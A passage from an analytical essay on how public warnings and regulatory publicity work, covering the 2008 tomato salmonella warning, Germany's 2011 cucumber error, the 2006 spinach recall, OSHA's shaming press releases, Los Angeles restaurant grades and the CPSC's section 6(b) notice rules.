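The kind of harm a warning did depended mostly on what alternatives people had. Smokers who gave up varenicline could turn to patches, which are less effective. A pregnant woman with a fever had almost nothing safer to take than paracetamol. The fall in doctor visits suggests that many depressed teenagers were not moving to another treatment at all, which is in principle the worst outcome because depression itself raises the risk of suicide. Good alternatives don't guarantee that people will respond to a warning, however, since doctors kept prescribing fluoroquinolones even though they had other antibiotics to choose from.

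Warnings seem to have had the largest effect when they came with restrictions. Varenicline use fell much further in the VHA, which required a risk assessment, than in Medicaid, and fentanyl prescribing in Valencia fell fastest while doctors had to fill in forms. Extra publicity or closer scrutiny accompanied the rules each time, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the rules. Still, it is plausible that the rules mattered, since a busy doctor who can overlook a letter will notice a form that delays the prescription.

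A restriction strengthens a warning's effect whether or not the warning is right. In Galicia, it reduced the use of a drug that can damage the liver among patients for whom no regulator had approved the drug. In the VHA, it probably further reduced the use of a drug that helps people stop smoking, because of a risk that the later trial did not confirm. Galicia's restriction was easier to correct, because doctors could override the block and each override left a record. If doctors overrode it nearly every time, the health service would learn within weeks that they thought the warning was wrong or had patients it didn't fit.

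## Food warnings that named the wrong product

In a food outbreak, officials know that people are ill but not always which food is responsible, whereas the drug cases were disputes about whether a known product did harm. Officials often have to name a food before the investigation ends, because people eat fresh produce or throw it away within weeks. American officials probably named the wrong food in 2008, and German officials certainly did in 2011. In 2006 the FDA correctly named spinach, but growers whose spinach was uncontaminated still lost money.

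### Tomatoes, then peppers

On 22 May 2008 New Mexico's health department told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about four people infected with the same rare strain of *Salmonella* Saintpaul. According to CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008), investigators interviewed 19 patients in detail and built a questionnaire from their answers. They then compared 51 patients with 106 healthy people of similar age from the same places. The patients were much more likely to have eaten raw tomatoes in the week before they fell ill.

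On 3 June the FDA told people in New Mexico and Texas to avoid certain raw red tomatoes, and on 7 June it extended the warning to the whole country. By then officials knew of 145 salmonella infections and 23 hospitalizations in 16 states, according to the appeal ruling in a grower's lawsuit, *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America* (Wilkinson, 2016). They had a strong statistical association between tomatoes and the infections, and they knew that tomatoes had carried salmonella before, but they had not found a contaminated tomato, or a farm or packer that could explain the cases.

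They also had an outdated picture of the outbreak, since the strain's genetic fingerprint took a median of 17 days from the start of an illness to reach the national database. More than 800 people had in fact fallen ill by 7 June, according to *Breakdown*, a review published that November by the Pew Charitable Trusts' Produce Safety Project.

In late June investigators looked at two groups of Texans who fell ill after eating at Mexican-style restaurants. Both groups had eaten fresh salsa, but one salsa contained canned tomatoes, so raw jalapeños were the likely source. On 1 July the FDA was still calling tomatoes the lead suspect. On 3 July Minnesota's health department told the FDA and CDC about its own evidence implicating jalapeños. CDC named hot peppers as a possible source on 7 July, the first national pepper advisory followed on 9 July, and the FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July.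 Four days later the FDA reported finding the outbreak strain on a jalapeño from a Texas distributor, and it later found the strain in serrano peppers and irrigation water on a Mexican farm.

Laboratories eventually confirmed 1,500 cases. About 21% of the patients went to hospital and two died, according to *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011).

Nobody ever found a contaminated tomato, but in its August report CDC still called tomatoes a possible source, particularly early in the outbreak. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) notes that the Mexican farm's pepper harvest lasted long enough to account for the entire outbreak. Tomatoes are therefore not needed to explain it, though they could still have played a part. The warning was probably a false alarm, and at best it named a minor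 source while missing the main one.

### How interviews can point to the wrong food

A **case-control study** compares what ill people ate with what similar healthy people ate. Its usual result is an odds ratio, which is the odds that a patient ate the food divided by the odds that a healthy person did. At the first Texas restaurant, 46 of 47 patients had eaten raw tomatoes, against 29 of 40 healthy diners:

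$$\frac{46/1}{29/11} \approx 17$$

Mody and colleagues got 18 after matching people by the date of their meal. That looks damning, but for raw jalapeños the matched ratio was 28, and the salsa contained both. When Mody and colleagues put the two ingredients into one model, the ratio for tomatoes fell to 1.0 (no association) and the ratio for jalapeños stayed at 25. Tomatoes had looked guilty because people ate them with the peppers. (The confidence interval for tomatoes ran from 0.01 to 81, so this restaurant alone could not have cleared them. The canned tomatoes in the other salsa were better evidence.)

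The original study could not make that adjustment because its questionnaire did not ask about hot peppers. Investigators had left peppers off because only five of the first 19 patients mentioned eating any. Without that question, the study also could not link peppers to the illnesses.

Asking patients about jalapeños might not have helped much. Three patients from the second Texas group took part in a national study. All three had eaten salsa made with jalapeños, but two said they had eaten no raw jalapeños, presumably because they didn't know what was in the salsa. In July, investigators in the Southwest asked which foods were in the house, whether or not anyone remembered eating them. Homes with a case of the illness were more likely to have had a jalapeño, but investigators found no such association when they asked people in the same homes what they had eaten.

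All 33 restaurants at the center of clusters of illness served raw tomatoes, while two of them served neither jalapeños nor serranos. This count favors tomatoes as the source, but it is very weak evidence because nearly every restaurant serves tomatoes.

### Why the FDA published anyway

At the 17 July briefing (FDA, 2008), David Acheson, the FDA's food safety chief, defended the decision by saying that the agency had often acted on interview studies without a positive sample. This is a reasonable policy for perishable food, because officials who wait for a contaminated item will usually find it after people have eaten the rest. The case count was also rising quickly, and the FDA could not know that more than half of the eventual patients were already ill.

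It is unclear whether the tomato warning protected anyone. Robert Tauxe of CDC told the briefing that about 33 people a day had fallen ill from 20 May to 10 June, and about 19 a day from 11 to 20 June. The warning may have contributed to this drop if some tomatoes were contaminated after all, or if people who avoided tomatoes also avoided salsa and the peppers in it. Or the supply of contaminated peppers may have been running out, since the Mexican farm stopped harvesting serranos on 31 May and jalapeños on 14 June. The Produce Safety Project thought the curve of cases looked like an outbreak that had peaked naturally just before the warning.

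Roughly 600 more people fell ill after the tomato warning. People who gave up tomatoes could still eat the peppers. On 24 June, 15 days before the pepper advisory, investigators began studying the restaurants that used canned tomatoes. The Produce Safety Project asked why officials had kept public attention on tomatoes for so long, and whether state and federal investigators were sharing results quickly enough. It could not tell how many illnesses changing the warning earlier would have prevented.

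People also applied the warning more broadly than the FDA intended. The agency had published a list of states and countries whose tomatoes were safe, and had said repeatedly that cherry tomatoes, grape tomatoes and tomatoes sold on the vine were fine. News reports left out the list, large retailers cleared their shelves, and many consumers stopped buying tomatoes of any kind. Official statements probably made this worse, because five agencies announced the outbreak separately over four days and gave different advice about who should avoid what.

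Growers' losses were clearly large, but the estimates come mostly from people who were seeking compensation, and none is an independent measurement. In July 2008 Brown (2008), testifying for Florida's tomato industry, put the loss to the state's growers and packers at $100 million. By October Florida growers were estimating at least $60 million, and the national figure was $140 million or more, according to *No U.S. aid for tomato growers* (Walker, 2008) in the Miami Herald. *Second District Farmer Speaks To Congressional Panel About Tomato Fiasco* (2008), from Congressman Sanford Bishop's office, gave an estimated loss of $13.9 million for Georgia's farmers.

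### Spanish cucumbers, then sprouts

On 19 May 2011 the Robert Koch Institute, the German public health agency, noticed an unusual number of adults in northern Germany with bloody diarrhea and a severe kidney complication called hemolytic uremic syndrome (HUS). On 25 May it and the federal food risk institute warned people not to eat cucumbers, lettuce or tomatoes. The warning did not single out any country.

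The next day, 26 May, officials in Hamburg, the city with the highest rate of infection, announced that they had found the dangerous type of *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak* reports that the evidence was a genetic test, which detected bacteria that make Shiga toxin, the poison that causes the disease. Many strains make that toxin, and *Public Health Research Resulting from One of the World's Largest Outbreaks* records that scientists had identified the outbreak strain as O104:H4 only the day before the announcement. So the officials knew that the cucumbers carried a harmful bacterium, but not whether it was the outbreak strain.

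The cucumbers were not the source of the outbreak. On 31 May Hamburg's health minister said the strain on them did not match the strain in patients. On 5 June investigators named sprouts as the suspected source, and five days later laboratories found O104:H4 on them. The sprouts came from a farm about 60 km from Hamburg, and the probable origin was a shipment of fenugreek seeds from Egypt. Germany reported 3,842 cases, including 855 of haemolytic uraemic syndrome, and 53 deaths, according to *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks*. Other counts differ slightly.

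The FDA's mistake was to rely on interviews without any contaminated food, whereas Hamburg found contaminated cucumbers and assumed that they explained the outbreak. It was sensible to take those cucumbers off sale whatever strain they carried, but not to tell the public that they were a source of the epidemic when a further test could settle the question within days.

Sprouts were as easy to overlook as jalapeños, since people often eat a few in a salad or sandwich without noticing. German investigators got around this partly by relying less on memory and using restaurant recipes to work out what diners had eaten. In *Identifying Risk Factors for Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli by Payment Information*, Wilking, Götsch and colleagues (2012) used payment data to study an outbreak among a Frankfurt company's employees. Such work takes time and trained staff, so it tends to come after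 the first warning.

Spanish exporters said they were losing about €200 million a week, though as in Florida, the estimate came from the people bearing the loss. Hamburg's announcement didn't cause all of the damage, because some came from the federal warning, which covered cucumbers from everywhere and stayed in force until 10 June.

### How the authorities corrected themselves

Hamburg took five days to withdraw its claim about the cucumbers, and the FDA took 40 to lift the tomato warning. A laboratory could disprove Hamburg's claim, but the FDA had reported a statistical association. FDA officials pointed out at the briefing that no number of clean tomatoes could prove that contaminated ones had never existed.

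The FDA therefore announced that the danger had passed, without saying that it had made a mistake. It reasoned that the suspect farms had stopped shipping, any tomatoes from the spring had gone, and tests along the supply chain had found nothing. When asked whether this absolved Florida, Acheson said it was "not saying that anybody was absolved", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Eating tomatoes now safe, FDA says*. Officials mentioned finding no problems with Florida's farmers only in answer to the last question, when a trade reporter asked how growers were supposed to plan for next year.

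The FDA issued both the warning and the correction through a press release and a briefing, so the correction took the same form as the warning, as ACUS had recommended. But shoppers would have learned only that tomatoes were safe again, while growers needed people to hear that tomatoes might never have been to blame. The FDA could have said so without claiming more than it knew.

### Who paid for the mistakes

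American growers tried two legal routes and lost on both. Seaside Farm, which had harvested tomatoes in South Carolina while the warning was in force, sued the government for negligence, claiming just over $15 million in losses. South Carolina had been on the FDA's safe list from the first day of the national warning. The court dismissed the case because federal law bars negligence claims over decisions that involve judgment and public policy, even when officials abuse their discretion. After three years and more than 25,000 pages of government documents, Seaside had found no rule that the FDA had broken, such as a duty to test tomatoes first. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2016. Judge Wilkinson wrote that if growers could sue over an early warning and patients over a late one, the FDA would be "between a rock and a hard place".

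DiMare Fresh and other growers argued that the FDA's 2008 tomato warning had in effect taken their property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Food Safety News' *Tomato Growers Want Compensation for Losses in 2008 Outbreak* put the claim at about $40 million for 17 growers. They lost in 2014 and again on appeal in 2015. Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues describe the appeal court's reasoning in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which the government filed when the growers turned to the Supreme Court. The court held that the government had taken nothing because the warning had not stopped anyone from selling tomatoes, and that whether the FDA was right about the tomatoes was "academic".

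The brief contrasts this with cases in which the government did restrict owners. An agriculture department quarantine that blocked farmers from selling turkeys across state lines was a taking, and so was Florida's destruction of citrus plants that it feared were diseased. A grower may thus be better off under a ban than under a warning that destroys the market just as thoroughly, and an agency that worries about its budget has a reason to choose the warning. (The general rules on suing over a warning differ between countries, and the Kaspersky case illustrates the German ones.)

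The appeal court said that holding agencies accountable for mistaken warnings was a job for Congress. Florida lawmakers had already introduced a bill in Congress in 2008 to give growers and others $100 million, but Walker reported that the effort failed in the closing weeks of that year's session.

In June 2011 the European Union set aside €210 million to compensate growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces, courgettes and sweet peppers. Growers in any member state could apply without having to prove negligence, which avoided years in court. But the payments covered only part of the crops' normal price, and the full €210 million would have replaced about one week of the losses that Spanish exporters claimed.

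Growers had a better chance in court against Hamburg than against the FDA. Frunet, a Spanish exporter affected by Hamburg's cucumber announcement, sued the city, and in 2015 a Hamburg court reportedly found the city liable in principle. The amount Frunet eventually received is unclear.

### Spinach: a correct warning

On 14 September 2006 the FDA told Americans not to eat bagged spinach because it suspected the spinach carried a deadly strain of *E. coli*. The next day it extended the warning to all fresh spinach. The outbreak made 204 people ill, and three died. This time the interviews had identified the right food, and the FDA traced the outbreak to one brand of bagged spinach. Shops and restaurants removed all fresh spinach at once, and none was on the US market for five days. Spinach from the main growing region stayed off the market for another ten days. On 29 September the FDA announced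 that spinach was as safe as it had been before the outbreak.

Arnade, Calvin and Kuchler (2010), in *Consumers' Response to the 2006 Foodborne Illness Outbreak Linked to Spinach*, used shop scanner data from 140 weeks before the outbreak and 68 weeks from its start. They modeled what people would have spent on each kind of leafy green without the warning, and compared that with a simulation that included it:

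| Product | Largest early change | Week 26 | Week 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged spinach | −63% (week 3) | −17% | −10% |
| Loose spinach | −32% (week 1) | −2% | +15% |
| Iceberg lettuce | +13% (week 1) | +7% | +5% |
| Other loose lettuce | +20% (week 1) | +6% | 0% |
| All leafy greens | −7% (week 1) | 0% | 0% |

(The article's own table gives loose spinach in week 68 as −15%, but the text says 15% above, which fits the gains it reports for those months.)

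Spending on leafy greens as a whole recovered within 16 weeks, but spending on bagged spinach still hadn't recovered after 68. Over those 68 weeks, shoppers spent $202 million less on bagged spinach, a fall of 20%. Sales of other greens offset about 70% of that loss. Switching probably did shoppers little harm, since lettuce is an easy replacement. Spinach producers bore the cost, including those whose spinach was clean.

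Arnade and colleagues concluded that shoppers can make fine distinctions when officials give them the information. They later qualified this in *The changing role of consumers and suppliers in a food safety event* (Arnade, Kuchler and Calvin, 2016), which found that suppliers' responses had dominated the market's reaction. People can't buy spinach that a shop has taken off the shelf, so the early fall in sales is weak evidence of how shoppers read the warning. The slow recovery in sales of bagged spinach, months after it was back on the shelves, is better evidence of their caution.

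### Saying how uncertain a warning is

On 7 June 2008 the FDA could not have known that it was probably wrong, but it did know how it might be. Its evidence came from interviews, no one had found the strain on a tomato, and the questionnaire had left out hot peppers. A warning published during an investigation should state the equivalent facts, because they tell readers what could still change. It should also say which products are in the clear and when the next update will come. In June 2008 that could have read:

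> People who fell ill were more likely than their neighbors to have eaten raw tomatoes. We have not found the bacteria on any tomato, and we have not yet asked about some foods that people eat with tomatoes, such as hot peppers. Until we know more, we advise against eating raw red plum, Roma and round tomatoes, except from the places listed here. We do not suspect cherry tomatoes, grape tomatoes or tomatoes sold on the vine. We will update this advice within a week.

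It would have been enough for Hamburg to say that the cucumbers carried a dangerous bacterium and that tests were under way to show whether it was the outbreak strain.

Officials can also match the scope of their advice to the strength of the evidence. The FDA's pepper advice on 17 July covered only elderly people, young children and people with weak immune systems, and Tauxe explained that this limit reflected how certain officials were. CDC was open about its uncertainty on 7 July, when it listed tomatoes, hot peppers and cilantro as the leading possibilities and said it could neither blame nor rule out any one of them. That was accurate, but harder for shoppers to act on than a warning about one food.

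Careful wording has limits, since the press and shops ignored the FDA's list of safe tomatoes in 2008. Putting the exceptions in the headline, or on a map as the Produce Safety Project suggested, would make them harder to leave out. Some people may also take a hedged warning less seriously, though how many can't be measured from these outbreaks. This matters most when the warning is right, as it was with spinach, and officials can't know whether it is right when they write it.

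## Publishing violations: workplace safety press releases and restaurant hygiene grades

The FDA and the city of Hamburg named foods before they knew what was making people ill. A workplace safety agency usually names a company after inspecting it, so it is less likely to name the wrong one. It also has a different aim, to make companies behave better. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers.

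In the early 2000s, each of OSHA's ten regional offices decided for itself when to issue a press release about a fine. The New England and Southeast offices issued them for fines of $40,000 or more and the Midwest office for fines of $100,000 or more, while some offices issued almost none. In May 2009, headquarters set the threshold at $40,000 for seven regions and $45,000 for the other three.

Each release named the employer and described the violations and penalty, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and the industry's trade press. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA had about 2,100 inspectors for more than eight million workplaces, so most employers could expect never to see one.

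Each of these releases reports a fine, so it is not strictly a public warning. The releases are still useful evidence, because the cutoff lets researchers separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the fine.

### How the cutoff creates a comparison

Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, found in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that publicizing one workplace's violations led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. A 2017 draft of the paper describes his method in detail.

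Johnson used **regression discontinuity**, the cutoff design described earlier, to compare what happened around workplaces fined just above the cutoff with what happened around those fined just below it.

He was mainly interested in general deterrence, the effect on companies that OSHA had not named. He therefore looked at "peers", workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of a named one, whose managers and workers were likely to read the same newspaper or trade magazine. He counted the violations OSHA found when it inspected those peers over the next three years.

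The regions didn't follow the rule strictly. Some cases below the cutoff got a release and many above it did not, so crossing the line raised the chance of a release by only about 26 percentage points. Peers of workplaces just above the line had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than peers of those just below. If the releases caused that whole difference, the effect of a single release is

$$\frac{-0.45}{0.26} \approx -1.7 \text{ violations}$$

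Peers on the lower side averaged 2.36 violations, so a release cut violations by about 73%.

The method would fail if companies could control which side of the cutoff their fines fell on, for example by bargaining a fine down to $39,900. But OSHA had not made the cutoffs public, and Johnson found no bunching of fines just below them. He also found no effect at false cutoffs. Before 2009, fines just over $40,000 reduced peers' violations only in the two regions that already used that threshold, which is hard to explain except by the publicity.

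Complaints and accidents trigger many OSHA inspections, which could also distort the comparison. If a release frightened employers at the most dangerous workplaces into improving safety, those workplaces might have fewer accidents and drop out of the inspection records. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the result barely changed.

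Fewer violations don't necessarily mean fewer injuries, so he also counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of three or more workers. Around workplaces just above the cutoff, there were 0.13 fewer such inspections over three years, or 47% of the comparison group's average. The result is only modestly statistically significant (p = 0.041) because such accidents are rare. It also combines deaths with hospitalizations, so we can't tell from it how many lives the releases saved.

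### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

The published paper equates one press release with 210 additional inspections, while the 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40. Van Erp's review of the research still gives 40.

The difference comes mostly from how far the calculation reaches. The draft counted only peers within 5 kilometers, where OSHA carried out about 20 inspections. For the published version, Johnson told Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that he had used a radius of 31 miles (50 kilometers). OSHA made about 311 inspections in that area over three years, and a typical release reduced violations there by 30%. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Together these give

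$$\frac{311 \times 30\%}{48\%} \approx 194$$

which is close to 210, and rounding probably explains the gap.

This calculation favors press releases because it counts a release's effect on neighboring workplaces but counts an inspection's effect only on the workplace that OSHA visited. Johnson's draft cites research on environmental enforcement in which inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations statewide. A release also needs an inspection to report on, so an agency can't replace inspections with releases. The figure does support the narrower conclusion that an agency gets much more from an inspection that finds serious violations if it publicizes them.

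### Why other companies improved

A manager who reads about a competitor's fine might conclude that OSHA is enforcing its rules more actively, or might fear the reaction to a similar story about their own company. Johnson favors the second explanation. If managers were learning what OSHA was looking for, they should have fixed the problems that the release described, but other kinds of violation fell at least as much. The named companies also seemed to improve, although they had little to learn about OSHA's activity because they had already been inspected. This result comes from a small sample without construction firms, and Johnson calls it only suggestive.

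Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction. Workers who learn that a company is dangerous can quit, ask for more pay or demand repairs, which is easier where unions are strong. In areas with above-average union presence, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations among peers, whether or not those peers had a union. In areas with less union presence, it had no detectable effect. The results were almost the same when states were split by whether they have "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers opt out of dues.

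I would trust the pattern more than the size.

A fall of 3.9 violations is larger than the full comparison group's average of 2.36, so it can be right only if workplaces in unionized areas started with far more violations. States with strong unions also differ from the others in politics, industry and local press, and there is no similar cutoff to separate the effect of strong unions from the effects of those differences.

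*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used the same cutoff and found a similar pattern in the tips that workers send OSHA about hazards. It compared counties where OSHA issued a release with counties in the same state where a company in the same industry was fined at about the same time, but the fine was too small to trigger a release. Tips rose by about 15% over the next six months and then returned to normal. The rise appeared only when news outlets covered the release, and mainly in highly unionized states and in places far from an OSHA office.

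This amounts to less than one extra tip per release (0.79 a month × 6 months × 15% ≈ 0.7). Heese and Leonelli estimate that the 554 releases in their sample led to 172 more inspections and 144 fewer injuries. So few tips probably can't explain that large a fall in injuries, and part of it likely came from companies that improved without any tip. That would also fit Johnson's finding that violations stayed lower for three years, since a guard rail stays up after workers have forgotten the news story that prompted it.

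### What the study leaves open

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. This objection is weak against this design because the other variables should be much the same on both sides of the cutoff. His stronger complaint was that the policy tracked the size of the fine, so a company with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty got no release, however careless it was.

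Only about 1% of inspections ended in a penalty above the cutoff, so the study provides little evidence about publicizing small offenses. Johnson's results cover the states where OSHA enforces the law directly, except the regions around New York and Philadelphia, which ignored the cutoff. Companies also didn't know about the cutoff. If they had, some might have fought harder to keep a fine just below it, and OSHA would have publicized fewer cases.

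The study doesn't measure how much publicity harmed the named companies or how often OSHA got its facts wrong. *Press Releases Reduce Workplace Injuries* (Barab, 2017) quotes a lawyer for employers who complains that the facts behind the releases were "frequently incorrect" and that OSHA hurt good companies, but the lawyer gives no figures. Jordan Barab was OSHA's deputy head under Michaels, so he is hardly neutral either. A count of the publicized citations that OSHA later withdrew or reduced would help show how often it was wrong.

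### What happened to the policy

OSHA issued about 13 enforcement releases a month in early 2009 and 44 a month in early 2016, Barab reports. It issued nine in just over six months after Donald Trump took office in January 2017. By mid-May of that year it had imposed more than 200 penalties above $40,000 and had publicized two of them, according to Barab (2017). OSHA still kept a public list of large cases online, but Barab found that newspapers rarely covered a fine without a release, so a list that reporters have to search for is evidently a poor substitute.

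The releases later resumed, then stopped again when Trump returned to office. Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that a steady stream of them had ended on 16 January 2025. OSHA's *News Releases* page lists none for February 2025. From then until August 2026, it lists zero to six a month that name an employer for safety violations, many of them after a death. That is far below the 2016 rate, which suggests that OSHA no longer publicizes every large fine.

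Fewer cases may now qualify anyway. In July 2025 the Labor Department extended its largest discount for small employers, 70%, from those with up to 10 workers to those with up to 25, according to AIHA's *Department of Labor Lowers Penalties for Small Employers* (2025). The full discount reduces a $100,000 penalty to $30,000, which is below the old cutoff.

OSHA inspections also fell, from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025, according to figures from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in ISHN's *OSHA inspections drop, fatal and nonfatal injuries at longtime low* (2026). A simple before-and-after comparison of injuries can't show the effect of losing publicity, because OSHA cut inspections and penalties in the same year.

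### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades show inspection results directly to customers. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on their hygiene inspections. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post their grades, while in others posting was voluntary, at least at first.

In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after restaurants began posting hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted such grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

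Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive illnesses that grades should not affect. In principle the effect of grading is

$$(\Delta F_{LA} - \Delta F_{CA}) - (\Delta D_{LA} - \Delta D_{CA})$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in food-related admissions after January 1998, $\Delta D$ is the change in other digestive admissions, and *CA* is California without Los Angeles. This works only if Los Angeles and the rest of the state would have followed the same path without the grades.

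Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California, with admissions peaking in 1994. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they missed the peak that explained the later decline. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

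The original model had also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Once Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbors, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the whole state as the comparison and counted infections with campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning.

In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness had declined relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne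 Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removed the evidence for any effect, and that spillovers into neighboring counties would undermine the original comparison as well.

Ho and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because an outbreak explains the regional decline even if grades in one county had no effect in others. The grades may still have helped. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* that sounder methods can miss even a sizable benefit, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions.

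They did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and customers, which may well be right. But the inspectors who award the scores know that a bad grade can hurt a restaurant's business. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among inspectors in New York. Scores can therefore rise without kitchens getting cleaner. Johnson's study is less vulnerable to both problems because a regional trend would affect workplaces on both sides of the cutoff, and because serious accidents fell as well as the violations that inspectors record.

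### When publicity deters

In *Shaming and Compliance*, Judith van Erp, a Dutch scholar of regulation, distinguishes naming (an authority discloses the offense), blaming (the news reaches an audience) and shaming (the audience condemns the company). Publicity can fail at any of these steps.

Regulators have little control over whether the violations they publish reach the public. Journalists often ignore releases about small penalties, and van Erp found no predictable pattern in which offenders they cover. But coverage matters. She cites a study of American factories that had to disclose their toxic emissions, which found that factories covered by newspapers cut emissions by 29% more than the rest.

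The audience also has to care and be able to hurt the company. Tobacco, weapons and gambling firms do well despite bad reputations because their customers and investors don't mind. Share prices tend to fall after accounting fraud, which costs shareholders money, but not after environmental offenses, which harm other people. A company may respond just because it expects a reaction, and in the emissions research consumers did not act on the information. But Johnson's result suggests the threat has to be believable, since employers with weak unions nearby had little to fear and changed little.

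The threat of publication sometimes has more effect than publication itself. In 2012 Slovenia announced that it would publish the names of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than €5,000 in tax. Tax debts fell by 8.5% before the first list came out, but 96% of the businesses on that list were also on the next one. Van Erp reports the researchers' conclusion that publication had little effect on those named. But the businesses on the list had already ignored the threat, so they were probably the least willing or able to pay. The threat would also not work for long if the government never published. The researchers recommended a clear warning and time to pay before publication, much as ACUS wanted companies to have a chance to avoid publicity by stopping the practice.

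Van Erp points out that publicity can also drive away so many customers and investors that a company can no longer afford the equipment or training it needs to comply. Small firms are probably the most exposed, because they have less money in reserve and may depend on a few customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA release. But the press may ignore a little-known firm, and OSHA sets lower fines for smaller employers, which kept many of them below the cutoff for a press release. Van Erp presents no evidence comparing the damage by firm size.

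She concludes that naming offenders is a "risky tool" and that companies need the same procedural safeguards as in other enforcement. The legal scholar Sharon Yadin is more enthusiastic, arguing in *Regulatory Shaming* (2019) that publicity is cheaper and faster than other enforcement and lets citizens take part. She also considers publicity a fairly soft measure, because corporations, unlike people, can't feel shame.

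The last argument is the weakest. The owner of a ten-person roofing company can feel shame, and employees can lose their jobs whether or not the company has feelings. The argument also conflicts with the reason for expecting publicity to work. Michaels said company lawyers had told him their clients feared an OSHA release more than a fine. If that is true, publicity is a severe penalty that no judge has set.

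Yadin argues in The Regulatory Review's *Should Regulators Shame Companies into Compliance?* that regulators should weigh the costs to firms, choose the audience deliberately and check their legal authority before shaming companies. She would also let them criticize conduct that is legal but irresponsible. This is riskier than reporting a violation, because a company can more easily contest a finding that it broke a rule than a judgment about its morals.

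The tone of a release may matter too. Van Erp prefers publicity that condemns the offense while expressing confidence that the offender will improve, because a company that everyone has given up on has little reason to reform. Her evidence includes Australian taxpayers who felt stigmatized by the tax office and were more likely to report evading tax afterwards, though the causation may run either way. OSHA's releases could be much harsher. In one that Yadin quotes, the agency said that a company's violations reflected "a workplace that does not prioritize worker safety and health". Johnson found that releases from that period improved other companies' behavior, but he did not test whether gentler ones would have done as well.

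## The Peloton treadmill warning and a company's right to object first

OSHA's press releases described violations that its inspectors had already found. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods such as cribs and treadmills, often has to warn about a product that breaks no rule, and its evidence may be a few dozen injury reports. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 gives manufacturers advance notice of a warning and a chance to contest it before the public sees it, a protection the tomato growers of 2008 did not have.

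### What section 6(b) requires

Section 6(b) applies whenever a statement would let the public readily work out who made a product. It binds individual commissioners and staff as well as the agency, so an official who is worried about a product can't just tell a reporter. As the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets it out, the process has five steps:

1. CPSC sends the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days before publishing it, and gives the company a reasonable chance to comment.
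2. CPSC takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is fair in the circumstances, and that doing so serves the purposes of the Act.
3. If the company disputes a document's accuracy and CPSC decides to publish it anyway, the company gets at least five more days' notice.
4. Before the release date, the company can ask a federal court to block publication, which the judge may do if CPSC skipped the reasonable steps. If CPSC asks for a fast hearing, the judge must rule within 30 days.
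5. If the company asks, CPSC prints its comments, or a summary of them, alongside the warning.

A company that uses every step can delay a warning for about 50 days (15 + 5 + 30), even with a fast hearing. Without a fast hearing, the Act sets no deadline for the judge. Until 2008, the two notice periods were 30 and 10 days rather than 15 and 5.

CPSC can shorten both periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. It can skip the notice steps if it has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule, or is releasing information about a rulemaking or a formal proceeding. The full process therefore applies mainly to products that may be dangerous but are legal.

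Companies' own reports get extra protection. The Act requires companies to tell CPSC about potentially dangerous defects, but the agency generally can't publish those reports unless it has filed a complaint, reached a settlement, received the company's consent or made the urgency finding.

If CPSC finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading, it must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original publication, much as ACUS recommended in 1973. But CPSC decides whether it was wrong, so this duty is little help to a company whose objections the agency has already rejected.

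CPSC can issue a general alert without advance notice, although it must still have procedures to keep the alert accurate. Staff who are short of time therefore have a reason to leave out the company's name, even when parents need it.
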